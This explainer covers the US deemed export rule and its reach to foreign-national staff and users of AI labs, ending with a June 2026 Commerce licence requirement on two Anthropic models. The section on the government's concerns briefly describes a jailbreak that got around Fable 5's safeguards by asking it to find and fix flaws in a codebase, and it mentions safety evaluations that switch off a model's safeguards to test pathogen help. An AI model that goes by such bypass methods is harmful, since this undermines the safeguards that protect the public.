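# The deemed export rule and foreign-national researchers in US AI labs

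## What is the deemed export rule, and which employees does it cover?

Under the deemed export rule, part of United States export-control law, a company that shows or explains controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States is treated as having exported it to the employee's country. If shipping the technology to that country would require a government licence, the company generally needs a licence to share it with the employee.

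The deemed export rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these regulations. Weapons come under separate State Department rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities have dealt with the deemed export rule for decades. Companies that build frontier AI models now have reason to study it too, because they employ many foreign researchers and because in June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly barred the foreign staff of one such company, Anthropic, from two of its own models.

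A code review in California can count as an export because the valuable part of a chip design or manufacturing process is the knowledge, which people can take abroad with them. A ban on mailing a blueprint to Shanghai would achieve little if an engineer could study the same blueprint in San Jose and fly home. Congress accepted this reasoning in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind today's EAR. The act's definition of an export, in the copy hosted by CustomsMobile, includes releases to a foreign person in the United States.

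### The test, step by step

Whether an employer needs a licence depends on six things, and most everyday cases drop out before the last of them.

**The item must be subject to the EAR.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, covers all items in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are. "Item" means commodities, software and technology, so nearly everything in an American office is subject to the EAR. This only establishes jurisdiction, and a company can hold thousands of such items without ever needing a licence for any of them.

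**It must be technology or source code.** The Bureau of Industry and Security defines technology in section 772.1 as information, in any form including speech, that is necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for a few related activities such as installing and repairing it. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, and a compiler turns it into object code that a machine can run. The deemed export rule covers "technology" and source code "(but not object code)", so an engineer who only runs a compiled program has not received a deemed export, but one who reads its source code may have. A narrower rule applies to encryption code, which counts as exported only when it leaves the United States or when someone transfers it to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate.

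**Someone must release the technology or source code.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* lists two ways this can happen: "visual or other inspection" by a foreign person that reveals technology or source code, and an oral or written exchange. A visitor who walks past a locked server rack does not trigger a release, because the rack reveals no technology. A whiteboard session, a shared repository or a screen left open in a meeting can each be a release. So can handing over a password, if the sender knows that it will open controlled files to someone without authorisation. Access to files in encrypted form is not a release, provided that the encryption runs end to end and meets federal standards, and that nobody deliberately stores the files in a country under a US arms embargo.

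**The recipient must be a foreign person.** For individuals, this means anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder) or a protected individual under immigration law, such as a refugee or a person with asylum. Everyone on a temporary visa is a foreign person unless they also belong to one of those groups, so the rule covers most of the routes by which technology companies hire from abroad. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026), a law-firm alert to employers, lists the H-1B, L-1, O-1, TN and J-1 visas and the work periods that follow a student visa.

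The EAR treat a release to a foreign person as an export to a single country, the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". ITAR is stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for the university's own researchers, explains that a release under ITAR is an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency.

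**Exporting that item to that country must require a licence.** BIS maintains a Commerce Control List, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a short code such as 3E001. The first digit gives the broad field (3 is electronics, 4 is computers) and the letter gives the kind of item (D is software, E is technology). The D and E entries are the ones to check for a deemed export. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created one such number, 4E091, for model weights, the values an AI model learns in training. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Each entry also gives the reasons for control. Whether a licence is required depends on those reasons, the destination, the end user and the end use. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of them can go to most countries without a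 licence.

An export control can require a licence for shipments but not for deemed exports. On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced the controls that matter most to the AI industry, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a policy effective the same day excluded certain deemed exports from the licence requirements. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General objected in October 2023. It found that companies could reveal technology for advanced computing and chip manufacturing to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence, and that the exclusion might let that technology reach China. Whether sharing advanced chip technology with a Chinese national requires a licence therefore depends on the wording of the particular control.

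### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions take a great deal of scientific work out of the EAR altogether, whatever the recipient's nationality.

The exclusion for published information applies to unclassified technology and software that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction: a paper in a library, a talk at an open conference, code on a public website. It reaches back a little before publication as well. A researcher may send a manuscript, a dataset or an algorithm to foreign co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, so long as the intention is to make it public if they accept it. (Published encryption software and certain files for making firearms stay under control in some circumstances.)

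Universities rely heavily on the exclusion for fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly", and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology that arises from such research, and that the researchers intend to publish, is not subject to the EAR. The exclusion still applies if publication is briefly delayed to check for patentable ideas, or if a sponsor reviews a paper to make sure it does not reveal the sponsor's own confidential information.

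Companies that publish their findings can use the fundamental research exclusion, just as universities can. But AI labs keep their most valuable work private. Under a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, results become subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. A training method that a lab intends to publish next month may be outside the regulations today. If management then decides to keep the method as a trade secret, it becomes subject to them, even though the same people are working on it.

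Under a second note, the exclusion covers what comes out of fundamental research, but not controlled material that goes into it. A team that plans to publish its whole paper may still need a licence before a foreign member reads the proprietary code that runs the experiments. The licence is required only if the code matches an ECCN that needs one for that person's country, and much ordinary software matches none.

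### Three engineers

Suppose a lab has unpublished source code under an ECCN that requires a licence for China but not for Canada, and no exception or exclusion applies. Three engineers, all born in China, are due to review the code.

| Engineer | Foreign person? | Country that counts | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa | Yes | China | Yes |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No | None | No |
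| Chinese-born Canadian citizen on a work visa | Yes | Canada | No |

The engineer with the green card and the engineer on the H-1B hold the same passport, but only the first may read everything without a licence, because they have different US immigration statuses. The H-1B holder would no longer need a licence after becoming a permanent resident. The Canadian remains a foreign person, but the EAR treats sharing controlled technology with them as an export to Canada. ITAR would also treat it as an export to China, because of their earlier Chinese citizenship. Under the EAR, a Chinese citizen whose most recent status was permanent residency in Canada would also count as Canadian, even if they had never held a Canadian passport.

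An employer can settle most cases from a passport and a visa, which makes the rule easy to administer but also a rough measure of risk. For example, the employer needs a licence for someone who left China at the age of four and never took another citizenship, but not for someone who left at forty and became a Canadian citizen last year.

### The dispute over birthplace

That second case troubled the Commerce Department's inspector general, who in 2004 recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) use country of birth. According to the BIS *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2005*, the agency then invited comments on possible changes to the deemed export provisions. Universities and companies objected strongly. A birthplace test would have covered people who had been Canadian or British for most of their lives, and required employers to collect information they had no other reason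 to hold. In 2006 BIS dropped the proposal and kept using the most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

The regulation used to be vaguer than the practice. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* reproduces the older wording, which referred to an export to the foreign national's "home country or countries" and could reasonably be read to mean more than one country. In June 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) issued a final rule that set the current definitions of export, release and foreign person and added the single-country test to the text. The rule also narrowed the definition of release by dropping the use abroad of personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) had included.

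### Applying for a licence

The question usually comes up at hiring. An employer that petitions for an H-1B worker must certify on immigration Form I-129 either that it needs no export licence to release technology to that person or that it will obtain one before giving them access. Upadhyay warns employers against certifying without any analysis, because the government can hold them to the written statement. Civil fines under the EAR can exceed $374,000 per violation, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

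A deemed export application typically concerns one named person. The employer describes the job and the technology, explains how the person will get access to it, and attaches a résumé along with passport and visa details. While the application is pending, the person can work at the company, but not on the controlled technology.

Before deciding on an application, BIS seeks recommendations from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and from the intelligence agencies where appropriate. An Operating Committee of the departments settles disagreements. In fiscal 2023 it reviewed 614 cases, 45 of which went to a higher level of review, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. If BIS intends to refuse an application, it sends the applicant a letter with its reasons, and the refusal takes effect after 45 days unless the applicant persuades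 BIS to change its decision. Approvals often come with conditions. For example, the person may be allowed to see only the technology in the application, or the employer may have to follow a technology control plan, which is its written procedures for deciding who sees what.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes separate statistical analyses of deemed export licences, and the edition on its index in April 2024 covered 2018 to 2022. Its headline figures combine all licence applications, including those for deemed exports, so they give an employer little indication of the odds for a particular engineer. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days. It approved 85 percent, returned 13 percent without action and denied 2 percent.

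Applications involving China fare worse. Shepardson reported for Reuters that in fiscal 2022 the government approved about 70 percent of them, and that they took about 77 days, compared with 40 for applications in general. UrduPoint's *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* reports a slightly different count from a Commerce official's Senate testimony. That count expressly included deemed exports, and about 26 percent of the 5,064 applications were denied or returned. The testimony did not give separate figures for engineers and shipments.

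The wait has since grown for everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 62 days for calendar 2025, over about 30,500 applications, and describes this as roughly level with the 60 days of 2024 and well within the 90 days the law allows. A July 2026 letter to BIS on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compares the 62 days with 38 in 2023 and attributes the increase partly to the loss of about a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff. Both comparisons are accurate, but an average over processed applications can leave out those that are stalled. The letter cites reports of routine applications on hold indefinitely, and Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* describes an instruction in early 2025 to suspend all licence processing, which lasted for months. Employers who need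 to offer a start date may find that uncertainty harder to plan around than a two-month wait.

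## Which parts of an AI lab's work are controlled technology?

As of December 2026, most of a frontier lab's work needs no deemed export licence. The Commerce Control List has no entry for AI model weights, and none written specifically for the code and methods used to train models. It does cover information about advanced chips, but BIS exempts most releases of that information to employees in the United States. A model's answers are harder to classify because some may fit definitions that BIS wrote without AI models in mind.

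| Asset | Standing control in December 2026? | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No. BIS removed their entry, ECCN 4E091, in November 2026 | High |
| Training code and methods | No entry of their own, though a general entry could catch unusual code | Fairly high |
| Chip-design information | Yes, with wide exemptions for staff in the United States | High for the control, lower for the exemptions |
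| Model outputs | No entry of their own, but an answer may match an existing one | Unsettled |

A standing control binds every company. Commerce can also restrict a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

### Model weights and ECCN 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created an export control entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, which lasted 22 months. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to any country. The Bureau chose the weights because it regarded them as the part of a model most worth stealing. Rivals can often read about a model's architecture or reverse-engineer the supporting code, but training a new set of weights may be much harder. A thief can also copy the weights and send them anywhere immediately.

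The entry covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) puts the threshold at 10^26 computational operations in training. Developers could still publish open weights without a licence. BIS also put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a customer in Nairobi could use a model whose weights the developer could not send to Kenya without permission.

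The threshold could rise. Under a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a closed model was exempt from control if its training took fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If matching that model required 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, and its developer could ask BIS to confirm this. The reasoning was that there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download an equally good one.

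The bigger problem was that the threshold could not fall below 10^26 operations. Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that it used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. It attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. BIS had used computing power as a proxy for capability, and that proxy becomes less accurate as developers get more capability from each operation. Anthropic's report covers only its own released models, and labs may hold larger unreleased ones, so ECCN 4E091 might still have covered some models, but it would have missed several of those it was meant to control.

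### Why the entry reached employees

BIS classed model weights as technology, which is what the "E" in 4E091 stands for. It could have classed them as software instead, and its own explanation of the rule describes AI models as software programs. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. Weights are not source code that a person writes and reads, so as software they would probably have fallen outside the rule. Because they were classed as technology, a lab that gave a foreign engineer a copy of controlled weights was potentially exporting them to the engineer's country. The licence requirement was worldwide, so this applied to a British engineer as much as to a Chinese one.

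BIS then exempted most of the people it had just covered. The requirement did not apply to deemed exports for "permanent regular employees" of certain companies, under paragraph (a)(13) of *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. A company qualified if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

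The employee's nationality made no difference. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at Anthropic was exempt, while a Canadian with the same job at the San Francisco office of an Indian-owned company was not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was relying on the employer to control what its staff did with the weights. BIS had similarly agreed, in an earlier letter about licence conditions, that a "permanent employee" condition is meant to identify people whose actions the company can take responsibility for.

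To define "permanent and regular employee," the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pointed to its *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports*, which deals with releases by companies abroad. Under that section, the term means either someone the company employs for at least a year or a contractor who is effectively an employee. The contractor must have a long-term relationship with the company, work full time and only for it, take its direction on hours and duties, work where it assigns them, and sign a non-disclosure certification. If a staffing agency supplied the contractor, the agency can have no other role in the work.

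Some exemptions in § 734.20 require further safeguards. For example, an employer may have to check whether an employee has substantive contacts, such as regular travel or continuing payments, in a country under a US arms embargo. BIS reused the definition for model weights but left out these checks.

A contractor who spent two years working only for one lab, at its office and under its managers, would have qualified, but a security specialist who tested the model for six weeks or split the week between two labs would not have.

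An intern on a 12-week summer placement would not have qualified for the exemption, because the employment lasts less than a year and the contractor route requires a long-term relationship. A lab that hired the same person for a one-year residency would have had a good case.

A visiting researcher who stayed on a university's payroll and kept teaching there would not have qualified either, however long the visit, because they did not work exclusively for the lab. A British visitor might have been able to use a separate licence exception for partner countries, but a visitor from India or China would have needed a licence before receiving the weights.

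It is less clear whether new permanent hires meet the definition. "For not less than a year" most naturally describes the length of the job, which would cover someone on their first day. But in another paragraph of § 742.6, BIS says that certain staff need not meet the definition and gives the example that "they may be newly hired". This suggests BIS thought a new recruit might not count as permanent. On that reading, a lab would have needed a licence for many foreign researchers in their first year, when they would be learning the most.

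### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and tell its enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

The announcement did not amend the regulation, however. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO, Congress's audit office, whether Commerce had in effect made a new rule without sending it to Congress for review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the instruction not to enforce was a rule that required such review, but that the planned rescission was not yet final enough to judge. The text on weights was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, so labs had spent 18 months under a licence requirement that the responsible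 agency had promised not to enforce.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally ended ECCN 4E091 and most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms both removals. The interim final rule binds companies immediately while BIS collects comments. It mainly addresses overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing, and its controls over certain foreign-made chips still apply worldwide.

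Private model weights have no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List, so they are normally EAR99, and a lab can usually share them with foreign staff without a licence. The employee exclusion ended along with the control on weights, and labs don't ordinarily need it now.

### Training code and methods

Sharing unpublished training code with a foreign engineer needs a licence only if the code matches an entry on the export control list. The list has no entry for the code, data recipes or experimental results behind a general-purpose model. The nearest entries cover software and technology for advanced chips and for the computers that contain them. Training code runs on those computers, but it isn't part of the information needed to design or build them simply because it runs there. A team that writes chip design software has more reason to check whether its work is listed.

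In its security guidelines for overseas data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told operators to keep "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as confidential as model weights. But it never required a licence for the techniques, perhaps because they are so hard to define. A method may be a few sentences that an engineer remembers, whereas weights are a file, and a lab can count the operations that went into it. If Anthropic is right that algorithms now account for most of the progress, the 2025 rule covered weights but left out the training methods, which matter more.

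### Chip-design information

A lab that designs its own chips, or helps a supplier plan the next generation, may hold a good deal of controlled technology, while a lab that only buys chips may hold little. ECCN 3E001 on the Commerce Control List explicitly includes technology for developing or producing the advanced chips that BIS has restricted since October 2022.

Paragraph (a)(6)(iv) of § 742.6, in the June 2026 text, excludes deemed exports from the main licence requirements for advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. A Chinese citizen on a work visa could therefore help to design a chip in California that the employer could not sell in China without a licence. *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a legal summary of the 2022 rules, notes that anti-terrorism controls on some less advanced items still apply to deemed exports,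 but only where the employee would learn more than they could already lawfully see.

The Commerce Department's inspector general objected to the exclusion in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was also reconsidering it, and that month updated the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes BIS's request for comments on applying those controls to deemed exports. The exclusion was still in place in June 2026.

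The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was stricter in September 2024, when it added controls on quantum computing, some chipmaking items and gate-all-around transistors, a design for the most advanced chips in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. The rules depended on both an employee's nationality and their hiring date. Employees and contractors already in their jobs on 6 September 2024 could generally keep their access, including to later versions of the same technology. For people hired afterwards, BIS waived the licence for much of the technology unless their country was in Country Group D:1 or D:5. China is in both D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo, and D:1, a partly overlapping group that BIS uses for national-security controls.

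A quantum-computing company could therefore have two Chinese physicists on the same project and need a licence only for the one it hired in 2025. For the transistor technology, existing staff from D:1 and D:5 countries did not get the automatic exemption. BIS instead covered them with a general licence, a standing permission that a company can use without applying. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* says that the general licence requires annual reporting and that the exemptions were meant to avoid disrupting research already under way.

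BIS has thus used four different tests. It exempted all staff from the main chip controls in 2022, sorted them by nationality and hiring date in 2024, and looked at their employment status for model weights in 2025. For overseas data centres, the 2025 rule used past employment, which comes closest of the four to testing a person's actual ties. Operators were to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, and to look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company based in one.

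The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, and the related software and technology, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This requirement probably does not extend to deemed exports. If it did, a lab would need a licence before a Brazilian engineer in California could see its chip designs. BIS put the requirement in paragraph (a)(6)(iii), which is one of the paragraphs covered by the staff exclusion in (a)(6)(iv), and its summary of the rule announces no change to that exclusion. The requirement is meant to address chip diversion, and BIS waives it for US-headquartered recipients, subject to reporting. A lab with chip engineers on visas should still check the amended wording of (a)(6)(iv). If BIS had narrowed the exclusion, the change would affect Chinese staff much more than Brazilians.

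### Model outputs

Khawam and Schnabel, who write on AI and export law, argue that a model's answer can itself be controlled technology. The EAR defines technology by what the information is necessary for and does not require a human author. If an engineer's written instructions for producing a controlled item are technology, the same instructions should be technology when a model writes them.

A biological safety evaluation could give a lab's own staff access to controlled technology. Researchers might switch off an unreleased model's safeguards to test whether it can help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. The Commerce Control List covers certain pathogens and the technology for producing them. If the model writes a working protocol, a foreign researcher who reads the transcript may have received controlled technology, and the lab may have made a deemed export by giving them access, without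 knowing in advance what the transcript would contain.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already accepted the factual part of this argument. In the AI Diffusion Rule, it warned that a model could supply "protocols and troubleshooting information" to people who want to make chemical or biological weapons. BIS has long been lenient about software on remote servers, but that leniency has conditions. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has held that foreign users of such software do not receive an export, provided that they cannot download it and do not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology, so a model's answer that contains controlled technology would not qualify.

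The strongest objection to treating a model's answers as controlled technology is that models learn largely from public text, and published information, such as the contents of a textbook, is outside the EAR. This objection holds for the great majority of answers, including many alarming ones. It is less convincing for the answers that a safety evaluation is designed to find, because evaluators often want to know whether a model gives more help than a search engine would. Sometimes the model only saves time by gathering public facts that a patient reader could have found. But if it diagnoses a failed experiment or works out a step that nobody has written down, no publication may contain that information.

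Even if Khawam and Schnabel are right, the licensing system is a poor fit for this kind of release. An employer has to describe the technology when applying for a license, and a lab cannot describe an answer that the model has not yet given. But the lab can tell which evaluations are meant to draw out dangerous technical detail. The practical course is to check the subjects of those evaluations against the list beforehand and limit who reads the raw transcripts where an entry matches. The rest of the lab's foreign staff could keep using the model.

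## What happened when Commerce required a licence for Anthropic's own staff?

For two weeks in June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence from the Commerce Department before any foreign employee could use its new model Claude Mythos 5. The requirement lasted 18 days for a second model, Claude Fable 5. It also covered foreign customers, and because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce's legal case was strongest for employees who could copy the models' weights, and much weaker for employees and customers who only typed questions and read the answers.

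Commerce acted through an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells an individual company that it needs a licence for a specified item or transaction. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment, and the government does not publish them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule, but had never used one to cut off all foreign nationals worldwide.

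### The three letters

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its central passage, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

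Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models that night. Its technical staff met officials at Commerce three days later.

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, relaxed the rule for Mythos 5 only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and "Anthropic's foreign national employees" from the licence requirement. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

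| Did Anthropic need a licence to give access to... | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own foreign staff, for Mythos 5? | Yes | No | No |
| approved organisations' foreign staff, for Mythos 5? | Yes | No | No |
| other foreign persons, for Mythos 5? | Yes | Yes | No |
| any foreign person, for Fable 5? | Yes | Yes | No |

As the middle column shows, for four days a foreign researcher at Anthropic needed a licence to use the version that Anthropic had made safer for the public, but not the version with fewer safeguards.

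The withdrawal came with conditions. DW reports, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these commitments concerned its employees' nationality.

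### What worried the government

Lutnick cited a regulation on foreign military intelligence but did not explain the danger. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) includes the fullest account of the government's reasons, which comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a company that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards). The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a last resort.

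Anthropic described the technique very differently in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

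By the end of June, Anthropic had test results to support this. Three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese lab Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

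Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, though they are specific enough for Amazon or the government to dispute. They show that this particular jailbreak gave attackers little help, but the underlying model could be dangerous. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. An official who doubted that the safeguards would hold still had reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

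Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It is unclear whether they had reached that view by 12 June.

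Neither side alleged wrongdoing by a foreign employee. According to a reporter's post on Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban meant the company could not have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If that exchange is accurate, Commerce wanted the model off the market, and foreign staff lost access because the export controls it used work by excluding foreigners.

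### "Foreign person" and "foreign national"

Anthropic said publicly that the order covered "any foreign national", including its own employees. Lutnick had used the EAR's term, "foreign person", which is narrower for individuals because it excludes green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum.

Anthropic needed no licence to let a Chinese citizen with a green card use Mythos 5 in San Francisco, but it did need one for a Canadian on a work visa. A manager who followed the press statement instead of the letter would have locked out the green-card holder for no legal reason. Customers with green cards still lost access, because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone.

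Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted "foreign national employees", also using the looser term. The wording did no harm because green-card holders had never needed the exemption.

The letter was also broader than an ordinary deemed export control because it applied to foreign employees regardless of their country. ECCN 4E091 had also applied worldwide, but it had exempted permanent staff at American labs.

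### The first legal ground: emerging technology

Lutnick relied on two powers. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows Commerce to put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the department's first use of the provision against a commercially available AI model.

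The worldwide scope is a lesser problem, because this power does not depend on a list of hostile countries. The harder question is whether Commerce had properly identified an emerging technology. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the act requires before such a step (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

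Kessler's testimony the next month only partly answered the House members. He said there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because is-informed letters do not go through the process for licence applications. But the members were asking how the government decides that something is an emerging technology, not how it reviews an application.

Commerce dropped the requirement after 18 days and did not follow it with a general rule. In November, BIS removed the only entry for model weights. Commerce could reasonably argue that it had to act first because interim controls exist for emergencies and months of public comment would defeat their purpose, but a general rule afterwards would have made that argument more convincing.

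It is also unclear what the "technology" was, since information only counts as technology if it is necessary for another item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick did not identify the items for which Mythos and Fable were necessary. He could have named hacking tools, some of which the EAR already cover. Mayer Brown also notes that, if the models were the controlled item, Commerce was for the first time controlling an AI model itself rather than its weights or source code.

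Finally, the act is about technologies, but the letter named two products of one company. If several rival models could do what worried the government, a control on a technology should have covered them too.

### The second legal ground: military intelligence

Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This power covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS did not need an ECCN for the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern.

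The worldwide scope is the main problem here. A Norwegian researcher in San Francisco does not work for military intelligence and does not come from a listed country. To include her, Commerce has to argue that access might spread from her to someone who meets one of those criteria. That argument is somewhat plausible for customers, since a Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Singapore, and a ban limited to Chinese users would miss it. But the agency could also borrow an American's account, which the letter would not have prevented.

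The argument is weakest for employees, because Anthropic had chosen these people, knew who they were and could record what they did. Lutnick seems to have accepted this. According to Axios, his second letter followed an evaluation of the "diversion risks", and he exempted Anthropic's staff after concluding that appropriate safeguards were in place.

### Is using a model an export?

Both powers concern exports and transfers, so neither helps Commerce unless giving someone access to a model counts as an export or transfer. For years BIS had held that access to hosted software did not. In a 2009 advisory opinion it concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Those two opinions and another from 2011 are the basis for BIS's lenient treatment of software on remote servers. Mayer Brown says that industry relies widely on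 all three opinions and that BIS still has them on its website.

Using Fable is much like using any other online software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. The essay adds that BIS explained, when it rewrote its definitions in 2016, that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because such access does not reveal anything.

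Commerce's best response is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek do this. If a rival with access to a model can reproduce much of what it does, the government may fairly question whether it matters that the weights were not transferred.

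The essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. Distillation looks even less like a release of the original item, since the rival never recovers the weights and only trains a new model to behave like the old one. The existing definition of a release was not written for distillation, though it may still be a serious security problem.

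Commerce might instead have argued that particular answers were controlled technology. But Lutnick's requirement covered the models as a whole, and most of their output is not controlled technology.

The distinction between access and weights also applies to a lab's own staff. Suppose two British engineers work at Anthropic in San Francisco on temporary visas. One uses Mythos 5 through a chat window, as a customer would. The other maintains the servers that hold the weights and can copy the files. Under BIS's older opinions, the first engineer's use is not an export unless an answer contains controlled technology. There probably is an export when the second engineer opens or copies the weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". Permission to open the files may not count as an export by itself, but a lab would be unwise to rely on that, because the engineer could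 copy them so quickly.

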